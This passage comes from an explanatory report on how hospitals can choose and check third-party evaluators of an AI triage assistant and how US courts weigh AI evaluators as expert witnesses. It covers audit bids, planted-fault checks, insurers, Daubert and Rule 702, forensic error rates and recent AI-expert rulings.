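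There is less evidence on quality. In January 2025, the Pentagon's inspector general found weaknesses in how the department authorised CMMC assessors, including a lack of checks to make sure they met all the requirements. That finding doesn't show how well the assessors worked afterwards. To judge that, the Pentagon would need to repeat some of their assessments, or compare security breaches at similar companies with and without a certificate.

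AI would be harder to fit into such a programme, because there is no agreed set of requirements for a model's behaviour equivalent to the 110. Even so, *Frontier AI Auditing* urges governments to require audits when they buy frontier AI, with the strictest rules for health and defence. A government can probably get access that a hospital cannot, since few vendors would want to lose a government as a customer.

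### Three bids for the triage assistant

Suppose the hospital wants to know how often the assistant ranks seriously ill patients too low, and it receives three bids. The bidders and their answers are hypothetical.

| Question | Certifier accredited for ISO/IEC 42001 audits | Accredited application tester | Unaccredited research group |
|---|---|---|---|
| What will you examine? | The vendor's procedures for managing AI | Rankings of 2,000 past cases, false statements and data leaks | Rankings of 2,000 past cases, and types of patient the assistant ranks badly |
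| Which version? | No particular version | The one the hospital will install | An older one that the group already has |
| What access do you need? | The vendor's documents and staff | A test copy and its logs | A test copy, its logs and the vendor's training records |
| What will you leave out? | The accuracy of the rankings | The vendor's training data | Security |
| Who funds you? | The vendor pays for its certificate | The hospital, but the vendor is a client for other work | The hospital, but a rival vendor funds one researcher |
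| What serious faults have you reported? | Weak procedures at several companies | Three faults, in reports with the clients' names removed | Two faults in medical AI, which other researchers reproduced |
| Price | $30,000 | $80,000 | $110,000 |

The question about scope rules out the certifier. Its accreditation is genuine, but it covers work that will not show the hospital how the assistant ranks patients. If the vendor already has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the hospital can read it without paying for another audit.

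The hospital should then ask the application tester for the document that sets out its accredited scope. UKAS's *Schedule of Accreditation* (2025) for KPMG shows how specific that scope can be. It lists security testing of IT products at customers' premises, under the rules of a British government cybersecurity scheme. A salesperson could truthfully call KPMG an accredited testing laboratory, but the accreditation would not be evidence that KPMG can assess triage decisions. Suppose the application tester's scope covers false statements and data leaks but not medical rankings. The tester then has no more formal recognition than the research group on the hospital's main question.

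The research group's published discoveries are stronger evidence of the skill the hospital needs, because other researchers confirmed them. But the group's plan to test an old version and its inclusion of a researcher funded by a rival vendor are serious problems. The hospital should insist that the group test the version the hospital plans to install and exclude that researcher. It should also ask for evidence that the group can keep patients' records secure and finish on time, because a published paper doesn't show either.

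Good researchers may also lack a routine for examining how an organisation uses AI. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) offer a prototype with interview questions for each group of people involved, a grid for comparing a system with good practice, and a report template. They tried it on a private company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's housing allocation tool, and found early evidence that it was usable and could identify problems specific to each system. Two trials are not much evidence, but the interview questions could help the group avoid obvious omissions.

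The question about past adverse findings is the most awkward, because clients often require confidentiality. A bidder that can't show an old report may be able to put the hospital in touch with a client that received adverse findings. The hospital can also look for problems with the bidder itself. For example, the Singapore Accreditation Council's *CAB Status Update* lists laboratories and inspection bodies that have voluntarily withdrawn from accreditation, with the scope and date. A withdrawal is worth asking about, though it may have an innocent explanation, such as a laboratory closing a department.

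The research group is probably the best choice if the vendor gives it the current version and the training records. If the vendor refuses, the group loses much of its advantage, and the hospital might do better to hire the application tester and pay an independent emergency doctor to review the rankings. Either way, the hospital should tell the vendor which documents it could not see, and negotiate the price or the warranty accordingly.

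### Checking the winner with a known fault

The hospital can test whichever bidder it hires by including a fault it already knows about, most simply one from its own trial of the assistant. If staff noticed that the assistant ranked 20 patients with internal bleeding too low, the hospital can confirm that the current version still gets those cases wrong, then mix them into the 2,000 without telling the evaluator. A competent evaluator should report that the assistant ranks patients with internal bleeding too low, not just count 20 more errors.

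The hospital could also test whether the evaluator checks the recorded diagnoses by deliberately giving a few test cases the wrong final diagnosis. An evaluator that compares the assistant's rankings with the hospital's records without reading the notes would mark some good rankings as mistakes.

The hospital should disclose in the contract that it may include test items, without identifying them. Afterwards, it should reveal the items and have the evaluator recalculate the results without them, since 20 extra failures would add a full percentage point to the error rate.

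Missing one planted fault is stronger evidence that an evaluator is careless than finding it is that the evaluator is careful. Suppose a careful evaluator would notice the fault 90% of the time and a careless one 45% of the time, and the hospital initially thinks each equally likely. If the evaluator finds the fault, the chance that it is careful rises only to about 67%. If it misses the fault, the chance falls to about 15%. The hospital should therefore look closely at the rest of the evaluator's work after a miss, but be only mildly reassured by a success.

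### Buying together and relying on insurers

Few hospitals could afford a thorough evaluation alone. But 60 hospitals paying $5,000 each would raise $300,000, the low end of *Frontier AI Auditing*'s estimate for an AAL-1 audit. They could also employ a specialist to choose evaluators, keep records of which ones missed faults, and press the vendor for access on behalf of all 60 customers. Each hospital would then have to judge only whether the group was serving its interests.

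American hospitals already buy many supplies through group purchasing organisations, which commonly collect fees from vendors based on sales. A group with that income may not welcome a report that leads its members not to buy. The hospitals would be safer paying for evaluations separately and seeing the full reports. They should also check the assistant on their own patients, because a shared evaluation can miss problems with one hospital's software, and a mistake in it would affect all 60 hospitals.

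An insurer can also be a delegated expert, since it loses money when it misjudges a risk it covers. A hospital that cannot interpret an evaluation can still ask whether an insurer will cover harm from the assistant, up to what limit and with which exclusions. A refusal would be a useful warning. An offer of cover is harder to interpret, because the insurer may have set a high premium or excluded the failures that worry the hospital most.

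A company that both certifies an AI system and insures it has some reason to be strict, but only if it could lose enough on claims. Suppose the company earns $40,000 by certifying a weak triage assistant, and the policy pays out up to $2 million. If the weakness raises the chance of a full payout by 1 percentage point, the added expected loss is $20,000, and the company still gains by issuing the certificate. If it raises the chance by 5 points, the added expected loss is $100,000, and the company would do better to refuse. The certifier has less to lose if another insurer takes on most of the risk, so a buyer should ask who would pay a claim.

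## How courts weigh AI evaluators as experts

A hospital that trusts none of its bidders can postpone the purchase, but a court has to decide the case in front of it. Suppose the triage assistant ranks a man's heart attack as a minor complaint, he dies in the waiting room, and his family sues the vendor in a US federal court. The family's expert, an AI evaluator who ran the assistant on 2,000 past cases, wants to testify that the assistant was unsafe. The judge must first decide whether the jury may hear this opinion.

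### The gatekeeping test

For most of the 20th century, many American courts admitted expert evidence if specialists generally accepted the method behind it, a test that came from a 1923 case. The Supreme Court replaced this test for federal courts in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). It told trial judges to examine the expert's reasoning themselves and suggested five factors to consider. The Manhattan Institute, a think tank, quotes the Court's description of the inquiry as "a flexible one" that concerns methods, not conclusions. In 1999 the Court extended the judge's duty to engineers and other technical experts, so it applies to AI evaluators even if they describe their work as a craft rather than a science.

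The table applies the five factors to the family's expert.

| *Daubert* factor | What the evaluator can offer | Where the vendor will attack |
|---|---|---|
| Whether others can test the method | Cases, settings and scoring rules that another evaluator can rerun | The evaluator tested a different version of the assistant |
| Peer review and publication | Published research that uses similar tests | No outside reviewer has seen the test run for this lawsuit |
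| Known or potential error rate | A margin of error around the measured failure rate | Nobody knows how often the method condemns a sound system |
| Standards that control the work | A written procedure that follows published guidance | The guidance leaves the choice of prompts and graders open |
| General acceptance | Wide use of past cases with known diagnoses | Specialists do not agree on what failure rate is unsafe |

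Federal Rule of Evidence 702 sets the conditions an expert must meet. Since December 2023, the party calling a qualified expert has had to show that the testimony more likely than not meets four requirements:

- it will help the jury or judge;
- it rests on sufficient facts or data;
- it comes from reliable principles and methods;
- it applies them reliably to the facts of the case.

According to the *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), the amendment responded to many courts that had treated these requirements as matters for the jury to weigh. Before the amendment, a lenient judge might have admitted the evaluator's opinion even if it rested on only 40 test cases, and left the vendor's lawyers to criticise the small sample. The judge must now decide first whether 40 cases are enough.

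State courts can apply different standards. Courts in Illinois and New York still ask mainly whether experts in the field generally accept a method, as California courts do for new scientific techniques. This could make it harder to introduce evidence from a new auditing method in those states, however well the method performs on tests with known answers.

### Evidence without a known error rate

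Most AI evaluations have no known error rate in the sense that matters most to a court. Suppose a hospital's AI assistant ranked 60 of 2,000 patients too low, or 3%. The evaluator can calculate that the true rate for similar patients is probably between 2.3% and 3.8%. That range accounts only for chance in which cases were sampled, not for mistakes in the recorded diagnoses or differences between the test prompts and those the hospital uses.

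Measuring how often the method wrongly calls a system unsafe requires testing it on many systems already known to be safe. An evaluator that raised no false alarms on ten safe systems could still have a false-alarm rate of up to about 26%. To support a claim that the rate is below 5%, it would need to test 59 safe systems without a false alarm.

A judge does not have to exclude the evaluator for lacking this figure, since no single factor is decisive. The figure also matters less when the failure is easy to demonstrate. If the evaluator enters the dead man's notes into the version the hospital used, and the assistant ranks him too low ten times out of ten, the jurors can see the failure themselves. Testimony that the assistant has no such fault depends much more on trust in the method, so missing error rates may hurt the vendor's experts more than the family's.

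Showing a failure does not by itself show that the product was unsafe. If triage nurses rank 4% of similar patients too low, an assistant with a 3% failure rate may be an improvement. The evaluator will probably need help from an emergency doctor on this point. A judge could admit the test results but bar the evaluator from using the word "unsafe".

Lawyers can also consult several experts and call only one whose conclusion helps their case. Under the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, an expert who will testify must disclose the facts and data they considered, but the other side can seldom find out what a non-testifying consultant concluded. Suppose evaluators using a certain method wrongly judge a sound system to be faulty 10% of the time. If a party privately hires five of them and their errors are independent, there is a 41% chance that at least one will judge the system faulty. The vendor's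 best protection is to have its own expert rerun the test.

### How well judges understand the factors

*Daubert* relies on judges to assess scientific methods that few of them have studied. *Asking the gatekeepers* (Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues, 2001) surveyed a representative sample of 400 state court judges. The judges overwhelmingly supported their role as gatekeepers, but only 5% showed a clear understanding of falsifiability (the idea that a scientific claim must be possible to prove wrong), and only 4% showed one of error rates. They gave the most weight to general acceptance, the one factor a judge can apply by asking other people.

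The survey may understate what judges can do in a real case, because explaining a concept over the telephone is harder than applying it with briefs from both sides. It is also 25 years old, but later evidence mostly concerns how often judges exclude experts, which doesn't show whether they exclude the right ones. *The Gatekeeper's Toolbox* describes research by Lloyd Dixon and Brian Gill, who found that reliability became an issue in 76–89% of the challenges they studied in the four years after *Daubert*, up from 68–71% in the four years before. Judges also found experts unreliable more often. In surveys by the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, the share of judges who had admitted every expert without limits in their latest civil trial fell from 75% in 1991 to 59% in 1998.

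Dellefave (2026), in *What the New Reference Manual for Scientific Evidence Teaches Us About AI*, reports that the new edition of judges' reference manual on scientific evidence includes a chapter on AI that describes them as "AI gatekeepers". Dellefave expects disputes about admissibility to depend on what parties can learn about algorithms, training data and bias before trial. Judges can learn from such a chapter to ask for an error rate, but they still depend on someone having measured it.

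### The forensic precedent

Courts have faced the problem of missing error rates before, with forensic examiners. For decades they let examiners testify that a fingerprint or bullet matched, although few studies had measured how often examiners were wrong. In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group of scientists who advised the White House, argued that neither experience nor professional certification could substitute for measured error rates. For methods that depend on an examiner's judgment, it called for "black-box" studies, in which many examiners compare samples whose true origin the researchers know.

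PCAST found two suitable studies of fingerprint comparison. In the first, which the FBI helped run, examiners wrongly declared a match in 6 of 3,628 conclusive comparisons of prints from different people, or about 1 in 600. In the second, from a Florida police department, they did so in 42 of 995, or about 1 in 24, though 35 of those errors may have been clerical. PCAST accepted the method as valid but wanted jurors to hear that the error rate could plausibly be as high as 1 in 306 based on the first study and 1 in 18 based on the second. An AI evaluator's error rate would similarly depend on the models, people and conditions in the test.

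It would also depend on how the organiser scored cautious answers. The only suitable firearms study that PCAST found included 2,178 comparisons of cartridge cases from different guns. Examiners correctly ruled out a match in 1,421, wrongly declared a match in 22, and answered "inconclusive" in 735.

| Treatment of "inconclusive" | Calculation | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as correct | 22 ÷ 2,178 | 1.0% |
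| Left out | 22 ÷ 1,443 | 1.5% |
| Counts as an error | 757 ÷ 2,178 | 34.8% |

PCAST left inconclusive answers out of its error rates. Its critics and supporters have argued about that choice ever since, for much the same reasons as in the dispute over the 2023 firearms proficiency test. The equivalent for AI evaluators is a report that finds no evidence of danger but warns that testing was limited. A court that hears an evaluator's error rate should ask how the test's organiser scored such reports.

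PCAST found only one good study of firearms comparison, so it concluded that the method had not yet met its standard of validity. The Justice Department rejected PCAST's recommendations and later disputed that black-box studies were the only way to establish an error rate. Most courts kept admitting firearms examiners' testimony, but some limited it. In 2019 a judge in Washington, DC allowed an examiner to say only that a gun could not be excluded as the source. In 2023 Maryland's highest court ordered a new trial for a man convicted of murder because an examiner had told the jury without qualification that bullets came from his revolver. The official note to the 2023 amendment of Rule 702 advises judges to obtain an estimate of a forensic method's error rate where possible.

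Courts probably moved slowly because earlier judges had long admitted the same methods. AI evaluation has no such history, so judges are freer to demand evidence of accuracy. The first rulings matter a great deal because later judges may cite them instead of examining a method themselves.

### AI experts in court in 2026

The best-documented ruling comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which alleged that the company had betrayed its charitable mission. Musk's lawyers wanted to call Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, as an expert on AI safety, and OpenAI asked the court to exclude him. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers found him qualified in *Pretrial Order No. 2* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) because he had studied AI for nearly 50 years and published widely on its safety. She allowed him to testify that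 AI is transformative, that it carries substantial risks without further progress in controlling it, and that companies have strong incentives to pursue it anyway.

The judge excluded a fourth opinion from Russell, that the risks could become catastrophic if nobody addressed them. His report cited probabilities of human extinction that Musk's side said Russell did not adopt as his own, and an expert may not simply pass on other people's unsupported statements. Local News Matters reported that OpenAI's lawyer called such figures unscientific and likely to make jurors fear for their families. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), Musk's lawyer argued when the trial began that Russell could still mention the danger without numbers, but the judge refused, saying, "This is not a trial on the safety of AI."

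The order suggests that a distinguished AI expert can get general opinions admitted fairly easily. Russell had not examined OpenAI's own safety practices, and the judge did not require him to. An evaluator who says that a particular model caused a particular injury should expect harder questions about method. The jury never had to decide how much to believe the AI experts, because the case ended on the ground that Musk had sued too late, as PBS's *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* reported.

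An expert can avoid much of the argument about method by using the developer's own tests. Damon McCoy, a New York University professor and expert witness in New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta, cited internal tests in which Meta's chatbots broke the company's content policies up to 67% of the time, according to NYU Tandon's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots*. A company can hardly argue that a test it designed and used is unreliable, though it can dispute what the results mean. However, these tests reveal only the risks that the company chose to measure.

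Carelessness can disqualify an expert in any field. NWSidebar's *Federal Court Excludes Expert for AI 'Hallucinated' Citations* (2026) describes another 2026 case, in which a federal court in Washington state excluded a report containing citations invented by AI tools, finding that they made the expert's opinions inherently unreliable. Evaluators who use AI to draft reports run the same risk.

Product liability cases will likely test evaluators' methods more directly. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* reports that one court allowed such claims against the chatbot company Character.AI by treating its language model as a product. Plaintiffs can then argue that the model's design was defective, and they will usually need an expert to show it.

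### Neutral help for the judge

When opposing experts disagree, judges and jurors face the problem Goldman described, in which a layperson must choose between people who know more about the subject. Courts can get help from someone neither side hired, or change how they question the parties' experts.

| Kind of help | What the person or procedure does | How often courts use it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
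| Court-appointed expert (Rule 706) | Gives evidence that both sides can challenge | One federal judge in five had ever appointed one, according to a 1993 study | Jurors may defer to the expert too readily |
| Technical adviser | Explains the subject to the judge, usually in private | Rarely, mostly in patent and other complex cases | The parties may not hear the advice or be able to question it |
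| Special master | Supervises evidence or reports findings to the judge | Judges considered one in about 3 of every 1,000 federal civil cases in the late 1990s | Adds cost and another stage to the case |
| Experts questioned together | Makes rival experts discuss each issue in front of the judge | Often in some Australian courts, less in England and rarely in the United States | May favour the more forceful speaker |

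The 1993 study, by Joe Cecil and Thomas Willging of the Federal Judicial Center, found that about half of the judges who had appointed an expert had done so only once. Most judges thought appointing experts could be useful, but they were reluctant to interfere with the parties' presentation of the case and often noticed the need too late. Among 58 judges who described the outcome, only two said it went against the appointed expert's advice. This could mean the experts were right, but it also shows how much power judges give to the experts they appoint.

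A neutral expert can help resolve a dispute that affects many cases. In 1996 a federal judge overseeing thousands of lawsuits over silicone breast implants appointed four scientists to review whether the implants caused diseases of the immune system. They reported two years later that the evidence did not support a link. Two years is too long for an ordinary lawsuit, and an AI model at issue might be obsolete by then. A court would also struggle to find an AI specialist with no ties to either side, and if it appointed only one, that person's blind spots would have great influence.

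Australian judges question the parties' experts together, a procedure nicknamed "hot-tubbing", so that they don't have to pick one expert. The experts first meet without the lawyers and write a joint statement of where they agree and disagree. They then take the oath together, and the judge leads a discussion of each disputed point, during which the experts can question one another. England added the procedure to its civil rules in 2013. In a 2016 study for England's Civil Justice Council, people who had used it were mostly positive, but their satisfaction does not show that judges decided more accurately. In the United States, the procedure is best suited to trials without a jury.

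AI experts can also rerun their tests, so before the joint meeting the judge could order the same side-by-side run that a hospital might request when two reports conflict. This might settle much of the dispute without the judge needing to know which expert had better credentials. But the developer would have to keep a working copy of the model once it expected a lawsuit.

### When an AI supplies the evidence

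A party might offer the findings of an AI auditing agent, such as Petri, without an expert. Rule 702 covers an expert's reliance on the agent, but it does not clearly apply if a technician who only started the program hands its report to the court. Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap by applying Rule 702's four requirements to the output itself.

The federal rules committee published the proposal in August 2025, but decided in May 2026 not to advance it. Some commenters wanted to wait until there was a real problem. One witness at a January 2026 hearing had found no case in which anyone offered a generative AI's conclusions without an expert (U.S. Courts, 2026). The American Civil Liberties Union and others replied that parties already present AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Many commenters also thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad.

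Judge Furman, who chairs the committee, set out a revised draft that covers only AI. It would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, other proof could be enough, and some commenters suggested unbiased validation tests. For an auditing agent, one such test could be a proficiency test that asks it to find planted flaws, if the version that produced the evidence is the one that passed.

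Proposed Rule 707 is unlikely to help anyone soon. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put its earliest effective date more than three years away. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the wider AI project. The committee has also spent time on deepfakes, though only 15 of the 931 federal judges who answered a survey had seen a party allege one, according to Brinsa's *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (2026). Until a rule exists, an opponent can ask the judge to apply Rule 702's standards by analogy.

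### What an audit is worth after harm

California's SB 813 provides that, in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit performed under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Under the text in GovBuddy, failing to meet such a standard also does not by itself create liability. This resembles ordinary American negligence law, in which following industry practice helps a defendant but does not settle whether it took reasonable care.

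Read literally, the provision makes it relevant that an audit took place, whatever the audit found. A jury would still need to know the audit's scope, which version of the system it covered, and its result.

Relevant evidence can also be inadmissible. A written audit is an out-of-court statement, so a party that wants to prove the audit's findings may have to call the auditor as a witness. In the Musk case, OpenAI wanted to refer to a law firm's investigation into its 2023 dismissal of chief executive Sam Altman. The judge allowed witnesses to say that OpenAI had consulted lawyers, but not that a prominent firm had conducted an independent investigation on which the company relied. She reasoned that the second claim would require a separate trial about the investigation. A developer that cites its auditor's name to a jury could face the same objection.

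An unfavourable audit may be easier to use as evidence. If the triage vendor's auditor warned about heart attacks a year before the man died, his family can offer the report to show that the vendor knew of the danger, without relying on it to prove that the warning was correct. Developers therefore have a reason to commission audits through their lawyers and claim that the reports are confidential. Courts do not always accept this claim. After a 2019 data breach at Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over a security firm's report because it would have commissioned a similar one for business reasons anyway.

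### Suing the auditor

The family might also sue the auditor who had cleared the assistant. Courts have long hesitated to let outsiders sue auditors for carelessness, since a single report can reach thousands of readers who paid nothing for it. In 1931, a New York court rejected such a claim from a lender that had relied on an accountant's mistaken certificate. In 1992, California's highest court held that an auditor of financial accounts generally owes a duty of care only to its client. Outsiders can sue over careless misstatements if the auditor meant the report to influence them in a particular transaction, and a wider group can sue over fraud.

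Those cases concerned lost money, and courts are often more willing to allow claims over physical injury. In 1967 a federal court allowed a claim that Underwriters Laboratories had carelessly approved a fire extinguisher that exploded. Two years later, a California appeal court let a woman who had slipped in new shoes sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, which had given the shoes its seal of approval. By this reasoning, the dead man's family may have a better claim against the auditor than a hospital that only lost money on the assistant.

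The family would still have to prove that the auditor was careless and that a careful audit would have prevented the death. The outcome can be uncertain. In the PIP litigation, courts in different countries reached opposite conclusions about the same certifier. Before buying, a hospital can improve its own position by having the auditor agree in writing that the hospital may rely on the report. The auditor will probably ask for a higher fee or a cap on damages. If it refuses at any price, the hospital learns something about how much the auditor trusts its own work.
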